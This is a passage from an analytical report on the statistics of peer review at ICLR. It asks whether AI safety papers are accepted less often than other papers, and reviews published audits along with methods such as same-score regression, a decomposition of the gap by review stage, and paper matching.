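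That is the strongest sign of a raw gap in these figures, but there are two reasons to discount it. If a language model accepts far more papers in an area than people did, people probably accepted few there, so choosing areas by that difference favours low human rates. The area's boundaries may also have changed between 2023 and 2024, which would make it hard to tell whether its papers were treated better or the mix of papers improved.

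Neither figure is a rate for safety papers in the narrower sense. If a third of the papers in the 2024 area were about AI safety, and ICLR accepted 22% of those and 34% of the fairness, privacy and other papers, the area's overall rate would be 30%. That rate would look average despite the 12-point gap within the area.

The ICLR audit by Xu and colleagues gives a more pessimistic account of 2024. They write that three labels used only that year "show the most extreme disadvantages". One covers societal considerations and fairness, another covers representation learning in computer vision, and the third is for general machine learning, which could include almost any paper. They don't give acceptance rates for the three labels, and they caution that ambiguous definitions may explain part of the result.

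The phrase "most extreme" is hard to reconcile with an acceptance rate one point below average. The audit covers 7,237 papers and Zhang and colleagues' data covers 7,158, so the difference in denominators can't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the two other labels had acceptance rates low enough to pull down the conference average. General machine learning alone had 786 papers. In that case, an area at 30% could rank third from the bottom without being far below average. Or "most extreme" may refer to acceptance at a given reviewer score. Until someone publishes the full table, the 30% figure is the better guide because its numerator and denominator are both known.

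### Attacks and fairness at ICLR 2020

Two older studies of ICLR 2020 looked at narrower subjects than the official areas. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm to group 2,558 submissions by their titles, abstracts and keywords, giving more weight to technical terms that were distinctive of a paper. The algorithm repeatedly merged the most similar groups, which produced 99 clusters, some nested inside others. ICLR accepted 26.5% of submissions overall. The cluster with the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, was on black-box adversarial attacks, which fool a model without access to its internals. The cluster with the lowest, 10.53%, was on few-shot learning, where a model has to learn from only a handful of examples.

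This seems to count against the view that reviewers dislike safety work, at least if safety is defined broadly enough to include such attacks. But the study doesn't report cluster sizes, and the 53.33% rate may come from as few as 15 papers. Eight acceptances out of 15 would give that rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 75%, as would 16 out of 30, with a narrower interval.

The broader cluster on adversarial machine learning is more informative. Wang and colleagues number their clusters in order of acceptance rate, and this one is 31st. Its rate must lie between those of reinforcement learning (20th, 31.58%) and the language model BERT (38th, 27.27%), so it was at most five points above the conference average and may have been less than one point above it. At least in 2020, papers on attacking and defending models were accepted about as often as other papers, or slightly more often.

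Tran and colleagues' dataset covers ICLR from 2017 to 2020 and combines the reviews with authors' institutions, citation counts and dates of online preprints. They also asked OpenReview's maintainers for information on withdrawn papers. For the 2020 papers, they chose 11 topics by hand, including adversarial machine learning and fairness, wrote a short list of keywords for each, and put a paper in every topic whose keywords it contained. The adversarial list includes "backdoor", "poison" and "adversarial example". The fairness list consists of "gender", "racial", "racist", "biased", "unfair", "demographic" and "ethnic".

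Acceptance rates based on keywords can be unreliable. The fairness list, for example, will include a statistics paper about biased estimates and miss a paper on "fairness constraints" that uses none of the seven words. Many papers also count under more than one topic. Of the 1,605 papers that matched at least one topic, 772 matched several. A proof that a classifier resists attack would count under both theory and adversarial machine learning. Because shared papers count toward both rates, the difference in acceptance rate between two overlapping topics understates the difference between the papers that belong to only one of them.

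Tran and colleagues also used these topics to test whether women had a lower acceptance rate because they worked on less successful topics. Among papers with a labelled topic, ICLR accepted 22.1% of those with a woman as first author and 27.6% of those with a man. The researchers kept the women's mix of topics but gave each topic the men's acceptance rate. The result was 27.8%, so topics explained none of the gap. Someone studying safety papers could do the same with types of paper, keeping safety's mix of theory papers, benchmarks and attacks but giving each type the acceptance rate it has outside safety. Learning theory does well at ICLR, so a field with few theorems may have a low raw rate for that reason alone.

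### The best and worst of many topics

When a study reports acceptance rates for a hundred topics, the highest and lowest will look remarkable even if they differ only by chance. If 99 separate clusters of 15 papers all had the same underlying acceptance rate of 26.5%, a particular cluster would have about a 2.5% chance of getting 8 or more papers accepted, but the chance that at least one of the 99 did so would be about 91%. With 30 papers in each cluster, the chance that at least one got 16 or more accepted would be about 15%. The result for black-box attacks could therefore easily be luck if the cluster had about 15 papers, and would be moderately interesting if it had about 30.

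Xu and colleagues had many more papers and corrected for this problem. They sorted ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by matching patterns in titles and abstracts, and kept the 146 topics that had at least 250 papers and enough borderline cases. The pooled acceptance rate was 30.4%, and topic rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. At the 5% significance level, 59 topics differed from the pooled rate, compared with about 7 expected by chance if every topic had the same underlying rate.

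How many of those 59 deserve belief depends on how much one minds false alarms. Xu and colleagues applied three corrections:

| Correction | What it limits to 5% | Topics still significant |
|---|---|---|
| None | False alarms in each single test | 59 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false alarms among the topics flagged | 49 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | The same share, however the tests depend on each other | 31 |
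| Holm | The chance of even one false alarm | 19 |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli figure is probably the fairest, because the same paper can belong to several topics, so the tests are not independent. Xu and colleagues give examples of topics that remain significant after all three corrections. Medical imaging and graph contrastive learning do worse than average, and robot manipulation does better. None of these is a safety topic, but the study was not looking for safety topics in particular, and clusters of words may not match anyone's definition of safety.

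Testing each of the tracker's 17 safety subdomains separately has the same problem. Even if none of them truly differed from the rest of the conference, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would appear significantly different, assuming the tests are independent. With Holm's correction, a subdomain with 50 papers would need an acceptance rate nearly 20 percentage points from the average to count as significantly different. It makes more sense to choose one main comparison in advance, for safety papers as a whole, and to use the subdomain results to find questions to test on next year's data.

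Other raw rates in the audit suggest that safety papers should be compared with papers on other fast-growing topics. Xu and colleagues picked ten fast-growing topics, such as language model agents, and ten established ones that were growing slowly or shrinking, such as transfer learning. In 2025, ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers in the average fast-growing topic and 27.5% in the average established one. In 2026 the figures were 32.5% and 24.6%, with 28.5% for the whole conference. Safety research has also grown quickly, so if its acceptance rate matched the conference average, it would be doing worse than these other growing topics. However, authors also move towards topics with high acceptance rates, so growth may be a result of those rates as much as a cause.

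One of the growing topics, reducing language models' tendency to make things up, is close to safety. Its acceptance rate was 41.0% in 2025, almost nine points above the conference's overall rate, but it had only 39 papers that year, so the margin of error is 15 points. In 2026 it had 108 papers and an acceptance rate of 28.7%, almost exactly the conference average.

Acceptance rates for larger subjects also change from year to year. Graph and geometry learning went from 4.9 points above the ICLR average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026. The societal area's near-average rate in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about how often safety papers are accepted now.

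### Calculating the rates for 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a table of acceptance rates by primary area for ICLR 2025 or 2026. Xu and colleagues urge conferences to release one after every review cycle, broken down by reviewer score. Outsiders could also compile one from public records. Paper Copilot's data, which Xu and colleagues used, include the official area labels from 2024 onwards. For keyword searches or classification by a language model, they could use González-Márquez and Kobak's dataset, described in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). It contains the titles, abstracts, authors, scores and decisions of 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025.

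Before using any such dataset, an analyst should check what it counts as an acceptance. *Catalyst Papers* reports that ICLR's acceptance rate stayed between 26% and 33% over those nine years, but Wang and colleagues report 50.1% for 2017, with the same 489 submissions. The two studies presumably counted different decisions as acceptances.

The calculation itself would go as follows:

1. Take every submission from one year, including withdrawn papers, but set aside desk rejections and papers withdrawn before review.
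2. Label each paper as safety or other, and estimate $p$ and $m$ from hand-checked samples, as described earlier.
3. Count the accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers in each group, and calculate the acceptance rates both with and without the withdrawn ones.
4. Calculate the raw gap and its margin of error, then divide both by $p - m$ to correct for mislabelled papers.

ICLR 2026 is large enough for this to be worthwhile. If 8% of its 18,790 reviewed submissions, or about 1,500 papers, were about safety, the margin of error on the raw gap would be about 2.4 points. With a classifier for which $p - m$ is 0.7, the corrected margin would be about 3.4 points. The comparison would then detect a real gap of five points about four times in five, but it would usually miss a gap of two points.

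## Comparing papers that received the same reviewer scores

A gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers can arise when reviewers score them or when area chairs turn the scores into decisions. Analysts can isolate the second step by comparing papers with the same average score. Xu and colleagues did this for machine learning topics in their audit of ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. The topic effect they found is probably much smaller than their most striking figure, an eightfold difference between topics, and they give no separate result for safety in the text.

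### Testing whether topic adds anything to the score

They started with a model that predicts acceptance from a paper's average score $S$ and its year $Y$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma Y.$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of acceptance, which is zero when a paper has a 50% chance and negative when it has less. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much each extra point helps, and $\gamma$ lets the overall standard drift from year to year. They then added a term for every topic:

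$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma Y + \sum_k \delta_k T_k,$$

where $T_k$ is 1 if the paper belongs to topic $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A negative $\delta_k$ means that ICLR accepted papers on that topic less often than their scores and years would predict. If $\delta_k$ is −0.2, a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of acceptance has a 26% chance, while a paper with a 5% chance loses less than a point. Topic effects of this kind matter most for borderline papers.

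Adding terms to a model always improves its fit a little, even if the terms are meaningless. The usual way to check whether topics improve the fit by more than chance would is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the increase in the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the conference's actual decisions are under the model. If topic made no difference, each added term would raise the statistic by about 1 on average. Xu and colleagues added 277 terms and got 341.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.5% of the time.

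The p-value of 0.005 is a bit too low because a paper on three topics appears three times in the data. The 113,290 rows came from 44,177 papers, and allowing for the repetition raises the p-value to 0.018. A stricter version of the test used one row for each of 48,800 papers, the 146 largest topics, and a separate curve for each year to relate score to acceptance. The statistic was 180.4, compared with an expected 146, which gives a p-value of 0.028.

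All three results are significant at the 5% level, but not by much for a sample of nearly 50,000 papers. A large and widespread topic effect would have been unmistakable in a sample that size. The test also covers all the topics jointly, so it could be significant even if area chairs treated safety papers exactly like other papers with the same scores.

### Acceptance rates within score bands

Xu and colleagues also compared acceptance rates without using a model. They took the papers whose average score was within 0.125 of a given value, kept the topics with at least 50 such papers, and compared the five topics with the highest acceptance rates to the five with the lowest.

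| Average score | All papers | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

The eightfold ratio appears at scores of 4.5 and 5.0. Xu and colleagues call it an observed maximum rather than a typical effect, because picking out extremes exaggerates differences.

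Another reason to discount it is that the table pools six years of unadjusted scores, and the meaning of a 5 changed over those years. In 2022, reviewers chose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a 5 meant "marginally below the acceptance" threshold, according to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023). By 2026 the options were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (Kitch and Shah, 2026, *Learning What Evaluators Value*), so nobody could give a 5, and an average of 5 might come from two 4s and two 6s. ICLR's mean score also fell by nearly a point from 2025 to 2026, so a paper averaging 5.0 was slightly below average in 2025 and well above average in 2026.

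This matters because fast-growing topics have most of their papers in 2026. Suppose ICLR accepted 10% of papers with an average score of 5.0 in 2025 and 60% in 2026, whatever their topic. A topic with 90% of its 5.0 papers in 2026 would have an acceptance rate of 55% for those papers, and a topic with only 10% in 2026 would have a rate of 15%. The first rate is nearly four times the second, even though topic had no effect on acceptance.

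The joint test gives some reason to think this happened. If the ten extreme topics shared no papers, their distance from the overall rate at a score of 5.0 would alone add roughly 200 to a statistic of the kind described above. Yet when each year had its own score curve, the statistic for all 146 topics, at all scores, exceeded its chance value by only 34. Overlap between topics could explain part of the discrepancy, but differences between years probably explain much of the eightfold ratio.

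Xu and colleagues' figures for 2026 alone avoid this problem. Among 47 topics at scores near 5.0, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points, and the topic at the 90th percentile was 15.29 points above the topic at the 10th. These differences still include a lot of luck. If every topic had 50 papers in this band and a true acceptance rate of 30%, sampling error alone would produce a median difference of about 6.2 points. With 100 papers each, it would produce about 4.4 points, and a true rate of 50% would give similar figures. The true acceptance rates of two typical topics may therefore differ very little at the same score.

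They also adjusted scores for the year and estimated, for each of 278 topics, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance. This score ranged from 4.94 for chain-of-thought, where a language model writes out its reasoning in steps, to 5.75 for activation functions, a basic component of neural networks. These are again the extremes of a long list, and some estimates may be based on as few as 80 papers.

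Papers on topics with low acceptance rates seem both to receive lower scores and to be accepted less often at the same score. The 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates had an average adjusted score of 4.49, compared with 5.11 for the 20 with the highest, and ICLR accepted their papers less often at every score, by 7 to 21 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some gap at equal scores was bound to appear because they chose the groups by acceptance rate.

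Of the 20 topics for which Xu and colleagues give details, the closest to AI safety is reducing language models' tendency to make things up. In 2026 it had a median score of 4.00 and an acceptance rate of 28.7%. Three other fast-growing topics had the same median score, with acceptance rates of 26.1% to 31.6%. Six established topics did too, but their acceptance rates were only 15.0% to 25.6%. So this topic did about as well as the other fast-growing ones. However, topics with the same median can have different distributions of scores, and many people wouldn't count this work as AI safety.

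### Simple explanations that don't fit

Research communities might use the scale differently, with some scoring more harshly than others. Xu and colleagues standardised the ratings within each area to remove differences in average and spread, and 79% of the variation in acceptance rates between areas remained. This rules out only the simplest difference, in which a harsh community's scores are all shifted or compressed by a constant amount.

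Some topics might have a higher bar for acceptance because their reviewers are more expert and demand more. Those topics should then also have more confident reviewers, but the correlation between the bar and reviewer confidence was slightly negative, at −0.10. The reported p-value of 0.63 implies about 25 data points, whereas the 278 topics that the appendix mentions would give a p-value of about 0.09. With either p-value, the correlation doesn't support the explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it because self-reported confidence is a poor measure of expertise.

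Growth in an area's submissions from 2024 to 2026 had almost no correlation with the change in its acceptance rate (−0.05), which gives little evidence that an influx of weak papers lowered acceptance rates in growing areas. Submissions on datasets and benchmarks grew by 459%, but the area's acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 points. With only 21 areas, a correlation would have had to be stronger than about 0.43 to be statistically significant.

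The topics with a high bar overall had a higher bar on both soundness (3.48 against 3.31) and contribution (3.52 against 3.29). This suggests that area chairs don't weigh the subscores differently by topic, for instance by forgiving weaker experiments in a new field if the contribution is large. If they did, topics with a high bar on one subscore should have a lower bar on the other.

The most thorough check added other recorded information to the model, including how much the reviewers disagreed, how confident they were, how long their reviews were, and how often they and the authors replied. Nearly all of these differed by topic, and together they helped predict decisions. But the statistic for topic barely changed, from 180.4 to 184.3. Adding soundness, contribution and presentation scores to the 2024 to 2026 data made no difference either, so these measurements don't explain the remaining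 topic effect.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the same score leads to different decisions in different topics, and that outsiders can't tell whether area chairs are making sensible corrections or drifting. They call this a flaw in how the conference measures papers and don't claim that individuals are biased. Their evidence is observational. It also comes from only one conference, because they tried to repeat the audit on NeurIPS 2024 but lacked public rejected papers.

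### When area chairs have good reason to depart from the scores

The main objection to reading a same-score gap as favouritism is that area chairs are supposed to use their judgement. If reviewers in one area are harsh, a good area chair accepts papers there with lower scores. Xu and colleagues say that their data can't rule this out. They reply that a conference that needs such corrections should record them, which is reasonable, but they still concede that a same-score gap may be fair.

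Noise in the scores can also create a gap, even if area chairs have no view about topics. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The relation disappears if an analyst adjusts for the recorded temperature, but some of it remains if the analyst adjusts for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, because the ratings capture only part of the temperature. In 92% of their simulations, the analyst wrongly found that ice cream sales predicted deaths.

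At ICLR, a paper's average reviewer score is a rough measure of its quality. Suppose papers on one topic are better on average than those on another. Among papers that score 5.0, those on the stronger topic will still tend to be better, because more of them are good papers that had unlucky reviews. An area chair who reads the papers carefully will therefore accept a larger share of those on the stronger topic. Topic will then predict acceptance among papers with the same score, even though the area chair cares only about quality.

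A larger sample makes this worse, because the test detects the leftover relation more reliably. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, fairly weak correlations and moderately reliable measurements, a test that should have a false alarm rate of 5% has one of 76%. With much more reliable measurements, the rate is still 25%. A significant topic effect in ICLR's data is therefore weak evidence that area chairs prefer some topics to others. This doesn't refute Xu and colleagues, because their claim is about scores, not quality.

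Area chairs see the spread of reviewers' scores as well as the average. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) found that at ICLR 2025, papers with averages slightly below the borderline had a better chance of acceptance when reviewers disagreed more, perhaps because one enthusiastic reviewer could win over the area chair. Slightly above the borderline, papers with more disagreement had a worse chance. If safety papers divide reviewers more than other papers do, they could be accepted more often than other papers with the same average just below the borderline, and less often just above it. An analyst should therefore compare papers with a similar spread as well as a similar average.

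A submission's topic can also affect its chances because of how an institution is organised. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assigns each grant application to one of 24 institutes or centres, which have different budgets and priorities. Two applications with the same score can have different chances because they were assigned to different institutes based on their subjects. The same might happen to papers in different areas of a conference if the senior area chairs have different standards. Xu and colleagues considered whether area chairs set their thresholds to give each area a similar acceptance rate, but acceptance rates vary widely between topics, which is evidence against that.

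### Ethics review

Reviewers at ICLR can flag a paper for ethics review separately from scoring it, and a paper that explains how to attack a deployed system seems more likely to be flagged than one on optimization. If area chairs are reluctant to accept flagged papers, attack papers will be accepted less often than other papers with the same score, while safety papers on interpretability may not be affected.

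ICLR's account of its 2023 ethics review suggests the review had little direct effect. The program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and kept those that raised policy issues, such as plagiarism. The ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. Five papers were accepted on the condition that their authors address the committee's concerns. ICLR says it either accepted the rest after clarification or rejected them on technical merit.

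Ethics review mostly came after the scores. The organisers gave priority to papers averaging above 4.5 and looked at lower-scoring ones only if they were being considered for acceptance. But reviewers who worry about misuse may also lower their own scores, which the average would already reflect. ICLR doesn't say how many flagged papers were about attacks, so it makes sense to report the gap in acceptance rates at equal scores separately for attack papers and other safety papers.

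### Why a gap of zero proves little

Comparing papers with the same score does not detect bias in the scores. If reviewers mark every safety paper half a point too low and area chairs follow the scores exactly, the comparison will show no gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers.

A half-point difference in average score is large. ICLR 2026 had about four reviews per paper and ratings two points apart, so a paper's average fell by about half a point if one reviewer lowered their rating by one level. Kitch and Shah calculated that if ICLR had simply accepted the papers with the highest averages, a one-level change by one randomly chosen reviewer would have reversed the decision on about 30% of submissions.

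Suppose reviewers score safety papers half a point lower than equally good papers on other topics. The other papers are split evenly between average scores of 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0, so the safety papers are split evenly between 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. At the acceptance rates in the table of score bands, the conference accepts 41.6% of the other papers but only 24.6% of the safety papers, if area chairs follow the scores. The raw gap is 17 percentage points, even though there is no gap between safety papers and other papers with the same score.

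If the area chairs know about the penalty, they may treat each safety paper as if it had scored half a point more. Both groups then have the same overall acceptance rate, which is fair in this example. But a safety paper with a score of 5.0 has a 48.0% chance of acceptance, compared with 29.6% for a non-safety paper with the same score. An analyst who compared only papers with the same score would wrongly conclude that the area chairs favoured safety papers.

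### Splitting a raw gap between reviewers and area chairs

It is more informative to report both stages. Let $f_s(r)$ be the share of safety papers with average score $r$ and $a_s(r)$ the acceptance rate of safety papers at that score, with $f_o(r)$ and $a_o(r)$ the same quantities for other papers. The raw gap is

$$\sum_r f_s(r)\,a_s(r) - \sum_r f_o(r)\,a_o(r).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_r f_s(r)\,a_o(r)$ divides it into two parts:

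$$\underbrace{\sum_r \left[f_s(r) - f_o(r)\right] a_o(r)}_{\text{reviewer stage}} + \underbrace{\sum_r f_s(r)\left[a_s(r) - a_o(r)\right]}_{\text{area-chair stage}}.$$

The reviewer stage is the gap that would exist if area chairs treated safety papers like any others with the same scores. The area-chair stage is the same-score gap, averaged over the scores that safety papers received. For the papers in the half-point example, the parts are as follows:

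| What area chairs do | Reviewer stage | Area-chair stage | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the scores | −17 points | 0 | −17 points |
| Correct half of the penalty | −17 points | +8.5 points | −8.5 points |
| Correct all of it | −17 points | +17 points | 0 |

The split shows at which stage a gap arises, but not whether the gap is deserved. The numbers would match the first row exactly if the safety papers really had been half a point weaker and everyone had treated them fairly. In the imaginary conference at the start of the report, 40% of safety papers and 40% of other papers got high scores, so the reviewer stage is zero and the area-chair stage is +10 points. The reviewers there did mark down good safety papers, but the penalty doesn't show because the safety papers were better to begin with.

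*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) is an example from NIH grant review. It studies the step at which panels choose about half of the applications for discussion, largely on the basis of reviewers' preliminary scores. White applicants' proposals were chosen 12.3 percentage points more often than Black applicants' proposals. The paper estimates that this gap would shrink to 0.1 points (95% interval −2.7 to 2.9) if Black applicants' scores had the same distribution as those of white applicants in comparable review groups. Almost all of the gap was therefore already present in the scores.

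Reading this causally requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both the score and the selection. Prakash and colleagues note that aspects of a proposal's quality that the scores miss could violate this assumption. It would be at least as doubtful at ICLR, where area chairs are told to consider more than the scores.

NIH reviewers at the time scored each application on five criteria, such as significance and approach, and also gave it an overall score. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, found that the criterion scores fully accounted for the racial difference in overall scores. They concluded that the criterion scores "absorb rather than mitigate" the disparity. Comparing applications with equal criterion scores would have shown almost no racial gap in overall scores, but it wouldn't have shown whether the criterion scores were fair.

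Analysts could divide ICLR's reviewer stage in the same way. Kitch and Shah used 75,859 reviews from 2026 to estimate how reviewers usually turn their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. Contribution was by far the best predictor, and a reviewer's taste in subjects could easily affect that score. They then measured how far each review departed from the usual pattern and estimated that removing these departures would change nearly 16% of decisions, again assuming that ICLR accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. They published the list of reviews. If the overall ratings of safety papers tend to be lower than their subscores imply, that would suggest reviewers are penalising something the form doesn't ask about. If the ratings match what the subscores imply, any penalty must already be in the subscores.

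### Applying the method to safety papers

For safety papers, the model needs only one extra term in place of Xu and colleagues' 146 topics:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = f_Y(S) + \delta\,T_{\text{safety}},$$

where $f_Y$ is a separate score curve for each year. A single term is easier to test than a long list, and it answers the question directly. Comparing safety papers within one score band would be much less precise. If 150 safety papers had averages near 5.0 and 30% of them got in, the margin of error on that rate would be about 7 points. Using every score at once, with about 1,500 safety papers and scores that account for two fifths of the variation in decisions, the margin on the area-chair stage would be about 1.8 points.

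The 2025 data would suit this comparison better than the larger 2026 set. Yang and colleagues found that overall ratings changed during the discussion for 54.8% of ICLR 2025 papers. The public 2026 scores omit all such changes because they were reset after the identity leak, so using them would attribute some of the reviewers' effect on acceptance to the area chairs.

Decisions in 2025 also followed the scores unusually closely. Yang and colleagues found that the unpredictability of a paper's outcome, given its average score, had generally risen as the conference grew but fell well below the trend in 2025. Area chairs who follow the scores that closely have less room to add their own preferences or correct the reviewers'. A small difference in acceptance between safety papers and other papers with the same scores would therefore be unsurprising that year, and most of any disadvantage would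 have to come from the scores themselves.

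## Comparing matched papers

If ICLR accepts safety papers less often than other papers, the cause could be who writes them or what kind of study they report, rather than their subject. To check this by matching, an analyst pairs each safety paper with a paper on another subject that is similar in the measured traits likely to affect acceptance, then compares the two groups' acceptance rates. A study of authors' institutions at ICLR illustrates the method.

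### How it worked for institutions

In *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked whether area chairs' decisions depend on who wrote a paper. They began with 10,289 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 and kept the 5,313 with three or four reviewers and an average rating between 5 and 7, because ratings alone don't determine whether those papers are accepted.

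In a study like this, the "treatment" is what the analyst imagines changing. Chen and colleagues chose the area chair's perception of the authors. They imagined putting different names on a paper that had already been reviewed, then handing it to the area chair. Because the reviews exist before the names change, the treatment can't affect them, so matching on reviewer ratings is legitimate.

They ranked institutions by their past ICLR papers and averaged the ranks of each paper's authors. The treated group was the 1,585 papers in the top 30%. An algorithm then matched each of these with one of the other 3,728 papers. It gave high priority to matching the year and ratings exactly, so a 2017 paper rated 6, 5 and 5 would ideally be matched with another 2017 paper with the same ratings. Among those candidates, it favored papers with similar abstracts. It was also set up to make the two groups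 similar overall in topic, keywords, readability, the tone of the reviews, and the number of authors, figures, references and sections.

Researchers usually check whether matching succeeded with the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the feature. After matching, it was below 0.1 for every feature except the share of papers from 2017. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a machine learning algorithm could tell the groups apart from the features. It did no better than it would be expected to if the papers had been assigned to the groups at random.

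ICLR accepted 51.2% of the papers from highly ranked institutions and 53.7% of their matched partners. Both papers had the same outcome in most pairs, and the difference comes entirely from the other 396. ICLR accepted only the partner in 218 of these pairs and only the paper from the highly ranked institution in 178. Dividing 178 by 218 gives an odds ratio of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.00 and a p-value of 0.050.

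To test whether a larger gap in rank would reveal favouritism, they repeated the study with the top 20%, or 1,051 papers, and pushed the algorithm towards partners from much lower-ranked institutions. ICLR accepted 53.1% of the treated papers and 55.4% of the partners, an odds ratio of 0.83 (0.64 to 1.07). They found no evidence that area chairs favoured highly ranked institutions, and a weak hint of the opposite. They point out that the partners may have been better in ways the ratings didn't measure.

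### Safety as the treatment

The closest match for a safety paper is a paper that uses the same techniques for another purpose. For example, one team might search automatically for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules, while another searches for prompts that make it better at arithmetic. The match is inexact because changing a paper's subject, unlike changing the names on it, makes it hard to imagine as the same paper. In this comparison, the treatment is the reviewers' perception that a paper is about safety, which begins when they first open it.

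An analyst therefore cannot match on anything the reviewers produce, because it comes after the treatment. This excludes ratings, which were the most important item on Chen and colleagues' list.

| Feature | Match on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Year | Yes | Acceptance rates and rating scales change |
| Theory, new method, benchmark or attack | Yes | Some kinds of paper do better in any subject |
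| Length, figures, references | Yes | They roughly measure the amount of work |
| Authors' experience and institutions | Yes | They can affect both subject and acceptance |
| Preprint before review | Yes | It can reveal the authors' names |
| Reviewer scores and confidence | No | Reviewers' opinion of the subject can change them |
| Tone of reviews, length of discussion | No | The same |
| Primary area | Not in the main comparison | Subject largely determines it |

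Matching papers on their review scores would make the study a same-score comparison, like that of Xu and colleagues. It would miss any difference in how reviewers scored safety papers and other papers.

Matching on primary area can hide a gap in acceptance rates, although the official label is easy to get. If everyone who reviews in the area that includes safety is harsh, this will affect a safety paper and its match from that area equally, and the gap will disappear. Matching on similar abstracts, which helped Chen and colleagues, has the same problem. An algorithm that looks for the abstract most like that of a jailbreak paper will find another jailbreak paper, or one that an analyst narrowly excluded from the safety group. An analyst would do better to match on a description of the methods that leaves out the paper's motivation.

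Matching authors by their number of past ICLR papers could make the acceptance gap look smaller than it is. If ICLR has treated safety papers unfairly for years, a safety researcher with three ICLR papers has probably done more good work than a researcher in another field with three, so matching would pair strong safety authors with weaker authors from other fields. Years since an author's first publication is a better measure because the conference can't affect it much.

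A paper's subject can also partly determine its type. If safety problems tend to require benchmarks, and reviewers dislike benchmarks, matching on type is appropriate for studying reviewers' attitudes to safety, but it hides a difficulty that safety researchers face.

Chen and colleagues' odds ratio depends on what they call a stability assumption, that area chairs respond only to whether a paper's institutions are in the top group, not to which institutions they are. The equivalent assumption for safety is that reviewers respond to all safety papers in the same way, which is doubtful because the subfields differ so much.

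### Papers with no counterpart

Matching only works if there are similar non-safety papers to compare the safety papers with. Statisticians describe this with the propensity score, which here is the probability that a paper is about safety, given the features used for matching. Where that probability is close to 1, there are almost no non-safety papers to compare with, a problem called lack of overlap.

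Chen and colleagues had a small shortage of same-year matches. Their borderline papers from 2017 included 129 from highly ranked institutions but only 109 others, so some of the 129 had to be matched with papers from another year. The final comparison group contained 92 papers from 2017, so at least 37 pairs combined papers from different years. As a result, 2017 was the only feature that stayed out of balance.

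This problem would be more serious for safety papers. Some describe a threat model (an account of how an AI system could cause harm) and contain no experiments or theorems. Others propose definitions of agency or argue that a kind of oversight will fail. Few machine learning papers on other subjects resemble these, so an algorithm has to either match them badly or leave them unmatched.

Leaving out safety papers that have no good match is usually better than forcing one, but the result then covers only the matched papers. Suppose 850 of 1,000 safety papers have good partners, and the conference accepts 30% of those safety papers and 30% of their partners. It accepts 10% of the other 150 safety papers, which have no experiments. The matched gap is zero, although the conference accepted 27% of all the safety papers. An analyst can't tell whether the 150 did badly because they were about safety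 or because they had no experiments, since too few papers on other subjects lack experiments.

A regression would cover all 1,000 papers, but only by assuming that a lack of experiments hurts a safety paper's chances exactly as much as any other paper's. Matching shows which safety papers have no comparable non-safety paper. An analyst should report how many of these there were, what they were about, and how often the conference accepted them.

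Overlap should be good for ordinary experimental papers. Chen and colleagues had fewer than three candidate matches for each treated paper. If ICLR 2026 had about 1,500 safety papers, as assumed earlier, each would have more than eleven candidates, so the analyst could use several matches per safety paper. With acceptance rates of 24% and 30%, using five matches instead of one would reduce the margin of error on the gap from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.4.

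### Seniority

Tran and colleagues measured how much a well-known author helped a paper get accepted at ICLR 2020. They predicted acceptance from the average reviewer score, whether the paper came from one of the ten highest-ranked universities, and the reputation of the last author, who is usually the senior one in machine learning. They measured reputation as the logarithm of one plus the author's citations per paper. They report that having a last author of average reputation was equivalent to adding 0.16 points to a paper's reviewer score, and having a last author two standard deviations above average was equivalent to adding 0.29.

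Those figures compare the author with someone whose papers have no citations, so they exaggerate the difference between typical senior researchers. If safety papers' last authors were one standard deviation less well known than other last authors, the model would predict a loss of about 0.07 points. That would lower an even chance of acceptance to about 46%. Most papers are further from the borderline, so their chances would fall by less.

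The figures also cover only the area chair's decision, because Tran and colleagues held the score fixed. Experience probably matters more before that decision, since inexperienced authors tend to write weaker papers and present them less well. Papers with no author on the program committee had a low acceptance rate at ICLR 2026, which fits this explanation.

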